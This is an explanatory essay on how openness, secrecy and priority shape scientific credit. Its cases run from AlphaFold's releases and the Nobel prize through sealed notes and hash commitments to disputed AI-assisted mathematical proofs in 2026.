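DeepMind published the AlphaFold 2 paper on 15 July 2021. The supplement described the method in pseudocode, a readable outline of a program's steps. The paper also gave the training details, including the dates of the public databases DeepMind used. The main training run took about 11 days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores, an amount of computing that a well-funded university group could plausibly afford.

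DeepMind (2021) also released the program, with access to a trained model and a script for making predictions on new proteins. On 22 July, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory opened a free database of 350,000 predicted structures, including those of all of the roughly 20,000 human proteins, according to Chemistry World's *Machine learning delivers ‘human genome’ moment for proteins*. They expanded it to more than 200 million structures the following year.

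DeepMind did not release the code for training the network, and until January 2022 its licence barred commercial use of the trained model, although companies could use the program. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, later led a project called OpenFold that wrote and released its own training code. It could do so because DeepMind's paper explained the method and most of the data were already public. Journals had for decades required structural biologists to share their structures, which had also helped DeepMind develop AlphaFold.

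### Did a rival hasten the release?

On the day DeepMind published its paper, *Science* published one from Baker's group on a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The group had posted a draft online in June. The order of events makes it unlikely that competition forced DeepMind to be open, though it looked that way to some observers.

| Date | DeepMind | Baker's group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | Wins CASP and says it is preparing a paper | Comes second |
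| 11 May 2021 | *Nature* receives the paper | |
| Mid-June 2021 | | Posts the RoseTTAFold draft |
| 18 June 2021 | Hassabis says the paper is under review and that open-source code will come with it | |
| 12 July 2021 | *Nature* accepts the paper | |
| 15 July 2021 | Publishes the paper and code | Publishes in *Science* |

DeepMind submitted the AlphaFold2 paper to *Nature* about five weeks before Baker's group posted its RoseTTAFold draft. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that DeepMind was already planning to release the code well before that draft appeared. He had publicly questioned whether the company would disclose its method, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it.

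DeepMind and the University of Washington described the release differently. In a statement that Kahn quoted, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the company had "pledged to share our methods" and was now taking the first step. The University of Washington's announcement, UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, said that scientists' months-long wait for this kind of access was over. It said that, unlike DeepMind, the university's team had already made its method freely available, and that more than 140 research teams had downloaded the program. By the end of that day, DeepMind had made its method freely available too.

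Competition may still have affected the last few weeks before publication. Hassabis gave his update about three days after the RoseTTAFold draft appeared, and *Nature* published DeepMind's paper only three days after accepting it, faster than journals usually do, and on the same day as the rival paper in *Science*. DeepMind's priority for the CASP result was secure, but biologists were about to choose a tool and would cite whichever one they adopted. DeepMind may also have expected competitors from the start, because it had shown at CASP that the problem could be solved, and anyone planning a paper in December 2020 would have known that others would try to reproduce the work.

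DeepMind's partial disclosure helped its rivals. Baker said that his group's work was "really based on their advances", according to GeekWire. The RoseTTAFold paper, Baek (2021), also took AlphaFold 2's success at CASP as a starting point. AlQuraishi estimated that without DeepMind, academics would have needed at least five or six years to reach AlphaFold 2's level. Guided by a conference talk, Baker's group got most of the way there in under seven months. RoseTTAFold performed nearly as well as AlphaFold 2, according to a *Nature* news report republished by Portside.

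If DeepMind had kept the method private in 2021, biologists would have had a free alternative that was almost as good, and DeepMind would have lost much of the credit for the tool without keeping much of a lead. So rivalry probably brought publication forward by days or weeks and made the plan harder to change, but it did not cause DeepMind to choose openness.

### What the Academy credited

In October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the chemistry prize to Baker for designing new proteins, and the other half to Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures. Baker's half honoured work going back to a protein his group designed in 2003, not RoseTTAFold, so the two sides of the 2021 race shared the prize for different achievements.

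The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024) explains why Hassabis and Jumper received the prize. Researchers had tried to predict protein structures since the 1970s. With AlphaFold 2, the two men could predict the structures of nearly all the 200 million proteins that researchers had identified, and more than two million people in 190 countries had used the tool. The Academy's examples of its use included research on antibiotic resistance and on enzymes that break down plastic. The Academy did not mention the release of the code.

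The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, 33 of them at DeepMind, and lists 19 as equal contributors. Hassabis and Jumper are among the 19, but the Academy did not honour the other 17. A Nobel Prize can be shared by at most three people, and Baker was one of them, so only two places remained for AlphaFold.

The paper gave some guidance on how to fill them. It lists Jumper first and Hassabis last, the positions biologists usually reserve for the person who did most of the work and the person who directed it. They were also its two corresponding authors. Jumper had led the AlphaFold team, and Hassabis had run the company that paid for it.

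Other committees had chosen Hassabis and Jumper before the Academy did. The two had won a Breakthrough Prize (Meyer and Kahn, 2024, *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for Chemistry*) and the 2023 Lasker Award for basic medical research. In *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the Lasker Award, the biologist James Rothman (2023) credited the achievement to "Demis Hassabis and John Jumper and their coworkers." Each award made the next committee's choice easier to defend, much as Merton's Matthew effect would predict. The other 17 equal contributors can still point to the paper, which had received nearly 43,000 citations by November 2025, but few people outside the field could name them.

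### AlphaFold 3 without its code

By the time the prize came, DeepMind had become less open about its protein research. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The system predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. The paper described the method and included pseudocode, but not the code or the trained model.

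Outsiders could instead use a free website, but only for non-commercial work. At first it allowed ten predictions a day and offered only a short list of small molecules, which meant nobody could use it to test a new drug candidate. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's scientific research, told *Nature*'s reporters that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery.

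*Nature* requires authors to make their code available to readers. Within days of the paper's publication, a group of biologists sent the journal an open letter arguing that it had failed to enforce this policy, and that scientists could not properly test or build on the work without the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed it. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper and helped write the letter, had asked for the code during the review but had not received it.

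*Nature*'s editors defended the journal in an editorial later that month. They pointed out that its policy allows exceptions and that the pseudocode described the method in detail. More broadly, they argued that companies pay for most of the world's research and development but publish little of it in journals, and that more of it would go through peer review if journals worked with companies.

This defence is strongest if DeepMind would have refused to publish with the code. But on 13 May, five days after publication, Kohli promised to release the program and the trained model for academic use within six months. Since DeepMind agreed to this under public criticism, *Nature* could probably have obtained the same promise, or at least access for the reviewers, before publishing. Without public pressure, DeepMind might have refused, but the journal gave up its bargaining power by accepting the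 paper first.

The published description of AlphaFold 3 was useful even without the code. By September 2024, the Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had released systems modelled on AlphaFold 3. If DeepMind had issued only a short technical report, the two companies would have had much less to copy.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024, as it had promised. Anyone could download it, but only for non-commercial use. Academics had to apply for the trained model, and Google could refuse them. The terms also barred users from training competing systems on AlphaFold 3's predictions. Since competitors had already built their own versions, the release did Isomorphic little harm.

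### Isomorphic's next system

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a more powerful successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. It predicts how drugs and antibodies bind to proteins, how strongly a small molecule will bind, and where on a protein a drug might attach. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a public test of how well models handle unfamiliar molecules, and that it produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions on a difficult set of antibodies.

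Isomorphic published these results in a 27-page technical report but kept the method, the program and the trained model private. Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'* quoted AlQuraishi, who thought the advance was on the scale of a new AlphaFold but added, "we know nothing of the details." Max Jaderberg, the company's president, said the system was "profoundly different" from others and that the company had no plans to reveal how it worked. He hoped the report would spur on other teams.

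Outsiders disagreed about whether the secret behind Isomorphic's improvement was its methods or its data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside could tell how much of the improvement came from extra data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop an open competitor called Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was making large gains with public data. If Corso is right, rivals may catch up by finding better methods; otherwise, they would have to buy or collect their own data.

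Isomorphic's evidence is also weaker than DeepMind's was in 2020. At CASP, independent assessors compared predictions with answers the entrants had never seen. Isomorphic ran IsoDDE on tests whose answers were already public and chose which results to report. It included a binding task from the 2024 CASP contest, but only after the contest had ended. Its results are probably sound, and specialists took them seriously, but readers have to take more on trust than they did when AlphaFold 2 won CASP.

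| System | When the result became public | Description of the method | Program and trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | December 2018 | January 2020 | Code for the contest's proteins only |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | July 2021, in full | July 2021, with commercial use of the model from January 2022 |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | May 2024, with pseudocode | November 2024, for non-commercial use, with the model on application |
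| IsoDDE | February 2026 | None | None |

Individual researchers also lost visible credit. The AlphaFold 2 paper names all 34 of its authors, but Isomorphic asks readers to cite the report under the name "Isomorphic Labs Team", much as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### The team disperses

In June 2026 Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Singh's *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports that he called DeepMind a "special place" in a post on X, and that the company thanked him for his contributions to science and AI. Alexander Pritzel and Jonas Adler, who also co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper, soon followed him.

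Nolan reported that, according to Zeki Data, 13 of the 29 named AlphaFold 2 authors had left DeepMind by August 2026. The paper lists 34 authors, so Zeki presumably left some out. Those who had left included David Silver and Oriol Vinyals, who both went that year to start companies. In August, Hassabis also handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, another author.

Thirteen of the 29 people had left five years after the paper. If a tenth of a group leaves each year, about 41% will have gone after five years, or 12 people out of 29. The team therefore lost people at roughly the rate one would expect of any group of researchers whom rivals want to hire, and the departures can be explained without the prize or the stricter publication rules.

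In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year, some to projects related to Gemini and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic. This matters for openness because the people who knew most about AlphaFold were no longer working together on a system that DeepMind might publish.

### Whether the prize made a difference

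The Academy credited DeepMind's solution and its usefulness, not the company's openness. DeepMind could hardly have reached two million users without making AlphaFold 2 free, and this wide use probably helped the Academy to be sure of the work's importance only three years after publication. But a company can get many users without releasing its code. If DeepMind had offered AlphaFold 2 only through a free website, as it first did with AlphaFold 3, it might well have won the same prize.

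Commercial interest better explains the sequence of releases. Predicting a protein's shape on its own is useful to drug companies, but predicting how a drug binds to the protein is worth much more. When DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, Isomorphic had no customers, and Alphabet did not announce the company until that November. By the time AlphaFold 3 appeared, Isomorphic had signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could bring it nearly $3 billion. Three months after announcing IsoDDE, Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised another $2.1 billion, partly to develop the system further.

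Isomorphic had been a registered company since February 2021, so Alphabet was probably already considering a drug business when it gave AlphaFold 2 away. Openness was easy at that point because that business still had little to lose.

Safety could also explain some of the secrecy, but the case for this is weak. DeepMind consulted outside experts on the risks of AlphaFold 3, including its possible use in making biological weapons. However, the limits it chose mainly kept out commercial users, who are not the most likely people to build a weapon. Kohli had also named Isomorphic's business as a reason for the limits. The case is even weaker for IsoDDE, because Isomorphic could have described parts of its method without releasing a working system.

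The prize seems to have had little effect on later releases. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's program a month after the Nobel announcement, but it had already promised in May to do so. The next system, from Isomorphic, came 16 months after the prize and was the least open of the four. Isomorphic might have disclosed even less without the prize, but that seems unlikely because it published nothing about the system's method.

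The hope of a prize may have encouraged openness more than winning one did. In 2021, Hassabis and Jumper could reasonably have expected honours if biologists adopted AlphaFold 2, which would have given them another reason to release it. There is no public evidence of whether this influenced them. By 2026 they had already won, and much more money was at stake. Their half of the Nobel Prize was worth about $530,000, while Isomorphic's new investors had put in about 4,000 times as much.

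## Credit without publication

Isomorphic Labs has not told outsiders how its drug-design system works, yet specialists and investors think highly of it. In May 2024 Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly about whether unpublished work of this kind is science. Musk had just raised $6 billion for xAI and was inviting people to apply for jobs there. LeCun mocked the invitation, and Musk asked him what "science" he had done in the past five years. LeCun said he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. Musk told him to try harder, according to a Wall Street Journal article that EMEA Tribune (2024) republished.

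The next day LeCun wrote that "if it's not published, it's definitely not science", and Musk called this one of the dumbest things anyone had ever said, Benzinga reported. LeCun explained that research must be correct and reproducible, and that a publication must give enough detail for others to judge this. He said people who turned unpublished research into a product might die rich, but would be "a bit bitter and largely forgotten". After more objections, he made the weaker claim that research will probably have no impact unless its authors publish it "in some way".

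Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, praised scientists who publish despite getting less money and recognition than entrepreneurs. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, complained of arrogance and elitism. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that LeCun had confused publication with discovery and that a count of papers does not show progress.

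Marcus was right about discovery. Henry Cavendish found several laws of electricity in the eighteenth century whether or not he told anyone. But he gets credit for them because James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's notes in 1879, about 70 years after Cavendish died. LeCun's definition of science is partly a matter of choice, but his warning that secretive researchers will be forgotten is a prediction about credit. If researchers can earn recognition without disclosing their work, they lose less by keeping it secret than the classic argument about priority implies.

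### Sealed notes

Since 1735 the French Academy of Sciences has let people deposit a discovery in a sealed envelope. According to the Academy's *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the deposit gives the discovery a definite date without publication, but none of the legal rights of a patent. The depositor can ask the Academy to open the envelope or return it. Otherwise the Academy opens it after at least 100 years.

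People deposited more than 16,000 sealed notes with the French Academy of Sciences between 1735 and 1983, according to *Innovations et secrets, les « plis cachetés » de l'Académie des sciences*. The people who wrote some 7,000 notes from 1760 to 1960 included about 1,500 engineers and 1,400 doctors, but only 800 members of the Academy. So the service mostly helped people outside the scientific elite, including many who might have wanted to sell an invention. The Academy still receives about 50 deposits a year, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

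A sealed note can prove a date without winning its author much credit. In April 1877 the poet and inventor Charles Cros deposited a description of a machine for recording and playing back sound with the French Academy of Sciences. The Academy opened it at his request in December, just as Thomas Edison was finishing the first phonograph. Cros could show that he had thought of the idea independently, but most people credit Edison, who had a working machine.

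The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent the Academy a note on random processes in February 1940, while serving in the French army. He died that June as German troops closed in, and the Academy did not open the note until 2000. It contained a version of a formula that Kiyosi Itô had since discovered and published. Some authors now call it the Itô–Doeblin formula, but most still name only Itô, because they learned it from his work.

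### The fission papers of 1940

In the same month as Doeblin's deposit, the physicist Leo Szilard submitted a paper to the *Physical Review* on how to start a nuclear chain reaction in uranium and carbon. The journal's editor confirmed in a notice dated 14 February that he had forwarded the manuscript for publication (Tate, 1940). Szilard was using the paper partly as a threat. The American government had promised $6,000 for his experiments but had not paid, and Albert Einstein wrote that the paper would appear in due course if the government was not interested. A government committee then met Szilard and asked him to delay publication.

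Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists tried to restrict knowledge of chain reactions in the spring of 1939 because they foresaw nuclear weapons. Leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, he apparently refused because an American letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Most physicists then kept publishing for another year, since anyone who held back results could lose priority to someone who published.

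In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. Editors sent it papers they had doubts about publishing, and authors accepted its advice voluntarily. In May 1940, for example, the Princeton physicist Louis Turner wrote a letter suggesting that the common form of uranium could also become a source of atomic energy, and asked Szilard whether to withhold it. The *Physical Review* printed it only in 1946. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted reports on plutonium in 1941, which the journal also printed in 1946. It included the original dates and a note that the authors had held the reports back. Seaborg shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on elements heavier than uranium.

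Smyth hoped that publication after the war would give the authors the professional credit they deserved. In 1946 Tate was still discussing with the physicists Richard Tolman and Edward Condon whether it was time to publish, according to letters described by APS News (2024). The delay did Seaborg little harm because the committee was also holding back his American competitors and an independent journal had recorded the submission dates. A researcher under a company embargo has neither protection unless the company provides it.

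### What a hash proves

Anyone with a computer can now make the equivalent of a sealed note without an academy or a journal. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The most common one, SHA-256, always produces 64. Even a tiny change to the text gives an unrelated string. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible strings, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its string or to find two texts with the same string.

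A researcher who wants to claim a discovery without revealing it can use a hash as follows.

1. She writes out the result, with her name and a long random string at the end, and saves the file.
2. She computes the file's hash and posts it somewhere public that records the date and that she cannot alter later, such as a newspaper advertisement.
3. Months or years later, she publishes the file, including the random string.
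4. Readers compute the hash of the file themselves. If it matches the one she posted, the file must have existed by that date.

The random string stops rivals from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the words "the conjecture is false", a rival could hash both that sentence and "the conjecture is true" and see which hash matched. Including her name in the file stops someone else from copying the hash and later claiming the file as their own.

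A matching hash proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that it is right. In January 2013 the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced that they had solved the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about infinite-dimensional spaces. A few days later somebody found a gap in the argument, and they withdrew the paper (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). If they had posted only a hash, it would have established the date just as well, but nobody else could have read the argument and found the gap.

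A hash also does not prove that the author did the work, since she could have copied it from a colleague's draft. It does not show how many other hashes she posted, either. Someone could post one hash for each possible outcome of an experiment and later open only the correct one, appearing to have predicted the result. The method also depends on the hash function staying secure. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function that many programs still used.

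Hashes can make secrecy more attractive because they protect priority. In the two-stage race described earlier, a team facing a rival that would publish could expect 55 credits from publishing the first step and 52.5 from withholding it, because withholding would lose it the 30 credits for that step half the time. If the team had posted a hash and other researchers gave it a share *s* of those 30 credits, it could expect 52.5 + 15*s* from withholding. This exceeds 55 if *s* is above one sixth, so even a modest willingness to honour hashes could lead the team to withhold the step.

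If a researcher's employer has already imposed an embargo, her paper will stay private whatever she does, so posting a hash on the day she submits it for review can only help her. The company loses almost nothing, although its lawyers may not want rivals to know that a result exists. But custom currently gives priority to whoever publishes first, so *s* may be close to zero in most fields.

### What companies offer instead

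Company researchers also earn recognition from people who never read their work. The simplest kind is pay, since a high offer shows that a well-informed employer values a researcher even if the public doesn't know why.

EMEA Tribune estimated in 2024 that perhaps a couple of hundred people were qualified to work on certain pressing problems in AI. In a field that small, colleagues know who solved what, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. For example, a memo that Mark Zuckerberg sent to Meta's staff in June 2025 introduced 11 people joining a new AI laboratory and described what most of them had done for their previous employers. It credited Trapit Bansal with pioneering a way of training models to reason step by step and helping create OpenAI's "o-series" models. OpenAI had never published that method in full, but Bansal got credit for it from a rival company, and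 then from the newspapers that printed the memo.

Zuckerberg had an interest in making Meta's recruits sound impressive, and readers could not check his descriptions. But Meta was about to pay them a great deal, so it had good reason to find out what they had done. It could ask their former colleagues who was good without needing the recruits to explain how the method worked, which their confidentiality agreements would normally have prevented.

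Product launches make a few people famous. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, two researchers, Mark Chen and Barret Zoph, demonstrated it alongside Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, though hundreds of others had worked on the model. Seeing an idea in use can also be a reward, and EMEA Tribune describes this as part of the appeal of Elon Musk's companies.

Benchmark rankings mostly credit the company, and they can be misleading. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where users choose between answers from two unnamed models. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not release it, and the version it released ranked 32nd. Shivalika Singh and her colleagues later found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. A company that tests many models and reveals only the best can earn a high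 rank partly by luck, just as a forecaster can look accurate by publishing hashes of many predictions and revealing only the one that came true.

| Source of recognition | Who gives it | What a researcher can take to a new employer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares | The employer | Money and shares already earned, and a stronger position when negotiating |
| Reputation among insiders | Colleagues and former colleagues | Most of it, where people know those colleagues |
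| Contributor list | The company | A public record of having taken part, usually with little detail |
| Product launch | Customers and the press | A line on a CV, and fame for the few people who appeared |
| Benchmark ranking | Testers or users | Little, because the rank belongs to the model and soon goes out of date |

These substitutes work best for people who already know the right colleagues. A junior engineer who solves a hard problem in a secretive team depends on a few people remembering it and vouching for her. If she applies for a professorship, the committee will want publications, and a former manager's praise will hardly make up for a lack of them. LeCun's prediction looks too gloomy for an established researcher who plans to keep working at the leading companies, though it may still come true after everyone who worked with that researcher has retired.

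### Reports with thousands of names

Public reports do not always show who did what either. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, issued in July 2025, has more than 3,000 authors. The order of the names does not show who contributed most, because the team arranged them as a joke so that the first letters of the opening authors' first names spell out a sentence about Gemini models thinking and replying "in a flash". The list does show that each person worked on Gemini in some capacity, but a hiring committee could not use it to choose between two of them.

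Physicists dealt with long author lists before AI researchers did. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages. Committees that hire particle physicists therefore rely on letters from senior members of the collaboration and on the jobs that candidates held within it. This also depends on insider reputation, but the experiments are public, and hundreds of members who work for different universities can confirm or dispute the claims in a letter. At a company, nearly everyone who could confirm or dispute those claims has the same employer.

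A contributor list sorted by role gives readers more information than a company's name alone. The GPT-4 report groups contributors under headings such as pretraining, vision and deployment, and names the leaders of some parts. Readers can learn who led the work on long inputs, but not what was new about it. If a report has only a company's name on it, like Isomorphic's, readers know who is responsible for errors but not which scientists deserve credit.

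### A paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper signed "Claude, Anthropic" that settled the invariant subspace problem, which Cowen and Gallardo had tried to solve. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space while respecting addition and scaling. The question was whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller closed part of the space within itself. The paper constructs an operator that keeps none, so the answer is no.

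According to the paper's closing note, which Matemáticas y sus fronteras summarises, an internal research version of Claude found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing. The note also says that on 5 November Claude had read a construction from an OpenAI result released in October. That result concerned a more modest question about subspaces that stay fixed under every operator that commutes with a given one. OpenAI's proof keeps the building blocks of its operator apart, while Claude's joins copies of the same block through small changes.

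The byline gives readers less information than a human name would. "Claude" refers to a family of models, and outsiders cannot run the one that found this proof. The researchers who checked the argument are not authors, and the byline does not show how much people at Anthropic contributed by choosing the problem or steering the search. Since 2023, *Nature* has refused to accept AI systems as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Here, only Anthropic can take that responsibility.

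In August, Anthropic credited Claude with a result about the Riemann zeta function, which it said Claude had reached after "some encouraging prompts". It published detailed transcripts of the process with the paper (Anthropic, 2026), so readers can judge for themselves how much the prompts mattered.

Other papers written with AI have a researcher's reputation attached to them. On 23 August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning that mathematicians can cover it with complex-number coordinates that fit together smoothly. Quanta Magazine reported that he announced this in a tweet with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude, and that the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written". Making a proof public can therefore fail to help the experts who most want to understand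 it.

Correctness matters less to this question of credit when a computer can check the proof. Anthropic published a version of the invariant subspace proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A computer cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and Anthropic listed a few small differences between the Lean version and the paper. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore compared the statement with the original question and found that they matched. The auditors also rebuilt the proof, ran three separate checkers on it, and printed the SHA-256 hashes of Anthropic's files so that readers can confirm they have the same versions. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since written an explanation for human readers. All of this was possible because Anthropic had published the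 proof, and the same work can be done whoever the author is.

### Praise that rests on trust

The main objection to rewarding secret work is that outsiders cannot check it or build on it, so they have to trust whoever praises it. In Musk and LeCun's argument, for example, Musk said Tesla no longer made much use of convolutional networks, which LeCun had developed, in its self-driving software. VentureBeat reported that LeCun asked how else the cars could make sense of camera images in real time. Tesla had not published its design, so readers had to decide whom to believe.

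Outsiders can sometimes check what a secret system does without knowing how it works. The organisers of the CASP protein-prediction contest could confirm that AlphaFold 2's predictions were right months before DeepMind explained its method, and millions of people can judge a chatbot by using it. Such checks justify praise for the product, but they do not show which idea made it work or who had that idea. A company may credit a clever method for gains that came from more data.

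Building on a result takes more disclosure than checking it does. LeCun returned to this point in June 2024, when he wrote that secrecy hampers progress (Shibu, 2024, *Meta's AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash*). OpenAI's October release shows what others can do with a full proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) identified reusable methods in it and noted that the result about subspaces also settled a question of Richard Kadison's, a fact that OpenAI's summary had left out.

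Claude found its proof nine days after reading OpenAI's construction. Anthropic got credit for solving the more famous problem, while OpenAI got a mention in the closing note. The leading team in the two-stage race takes this risk when it publishes the first step. OpenAI could have protected its date in October by posting only a hash of its construction. Claude would then have had nothing to read on 5 November, and mathematicians might have waited longer for the answer.

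## The Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026: a dispute over priority

Claude could build on OpenAI's October construction because OpenAI had published it. About a month earlier, OpenAI had begun work on a much more famous problem after hearing only a rumour that someone else had solved it. The rumour concerned two mathematicians who had solved a related problem, partly with OpenAI's tools, but had not yet published.

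### The problem and the proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. They call this a blowup, or singularity. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out motion and so works against a blowup. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing a real fluid at a blowup.

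Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official version of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute. It lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. Under A and B, the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, the motion can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI proved C and D. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel precisely enough that the outside force stays smooth.

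Some experts regard the outside force as a loophole. Most of them write the problem without it, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, so OpenAI had solved the problem as Clay wrote it but not the one many mathematicians had in mind.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had proved that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth force. They had adapted a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that the method starts with a well-behaved flow and adds finer and finer corrections. Each correction makes the flow more extreme near the moment of blowup but needs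 only a tiny change in the force. When Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa added infinitely many corrections for the Euler equations, the total force was rough, but Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant that kept it smooth.

### How the race unfolded

The dates for August come from Buckmaster, and those for OpenAI's work come from the company.

| Date (2026) | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
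| 15 August | Obtain the Euler blowup | |
| 22 August | Finish checking it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour that others have solved two Millennium problems, and tries its model on all the open ones |
| 5 September | | Its agents find a Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first ones started |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice by phone | Finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
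| 7 September | Post their results at 11:58 p.m. New York time, with Buckmaster's account of the dispute | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof about 12 hours later |
| 20 November | Release a proof of a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force | |

OpenAI's timings imply that its first agents were running no later than about 8 a.m. on 2 September, within about a day of the rumour. The company gave each version of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents, and also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup in the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex, its coding tool, to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents.

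### Two accounts

Buckmaster gave his account in a statement he posted with the results. OpenAI replied in its announcement and through Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, and answered the claims about authorship in more detail in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

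| Disputed point | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI knew | News of the pair's progress reached OpenAI before it sent its first prompt, and almost nobody else was using their approach | It heard a rumour, realised only later whom it concerned, and saw none of the pair's work until they published it |
| The pair's data | They put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked about training twice and got no answer | Nobody accessed their data to solve the problem. It is unlikely, but possible, that de-identified data from their use of OpenAI's products helped improve its models |
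| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and complained that he worked at Anthropic | Bubeck "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from his own work, but thought an Anthropic employee should not author OpenAI's |

Buckmaster's suspicion about what OpenAI knew rests largely on the method. When he learned that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, he took it as "a bright red flag". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck told reporters OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. The article adds that the Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck denied that anyone had put the pair's prompts or proofs into OpenAI's models.

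The similarity is weak evidence of a leak, because OpenAI's agents could have found the method without one. Statements C and D mention the outside force, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, and the agents could read a saved copy of the internet. But outsiders do not know how much detail the rumour contained. If it mentioned fluids or an outside force, OpenAI would have known where to concentrate its agents. Dated copies of the prompts would help settle this. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of them, while Buckmaster, who has called for an independent investigation, says it showed him one.

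In the dispute over data, OpenAI flatly denies looking up a user's drafts but says only that it is unlikely to have trained a model on them. By default it does not train on business customers' data, and people with personal accounts can opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had.

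Two other mathematicians, Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, reportedly have a similar suspicion. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, relays a report that they believe OpenAI's Astra model absorbed their ChatGPT discussions of a group theory problem that it later solved. Nobody outside OpenAI can check such a claim. A cautious researcher might therefore keep unpublished ideas out of commercial AI tools, or use an open-weight model on her own computer.

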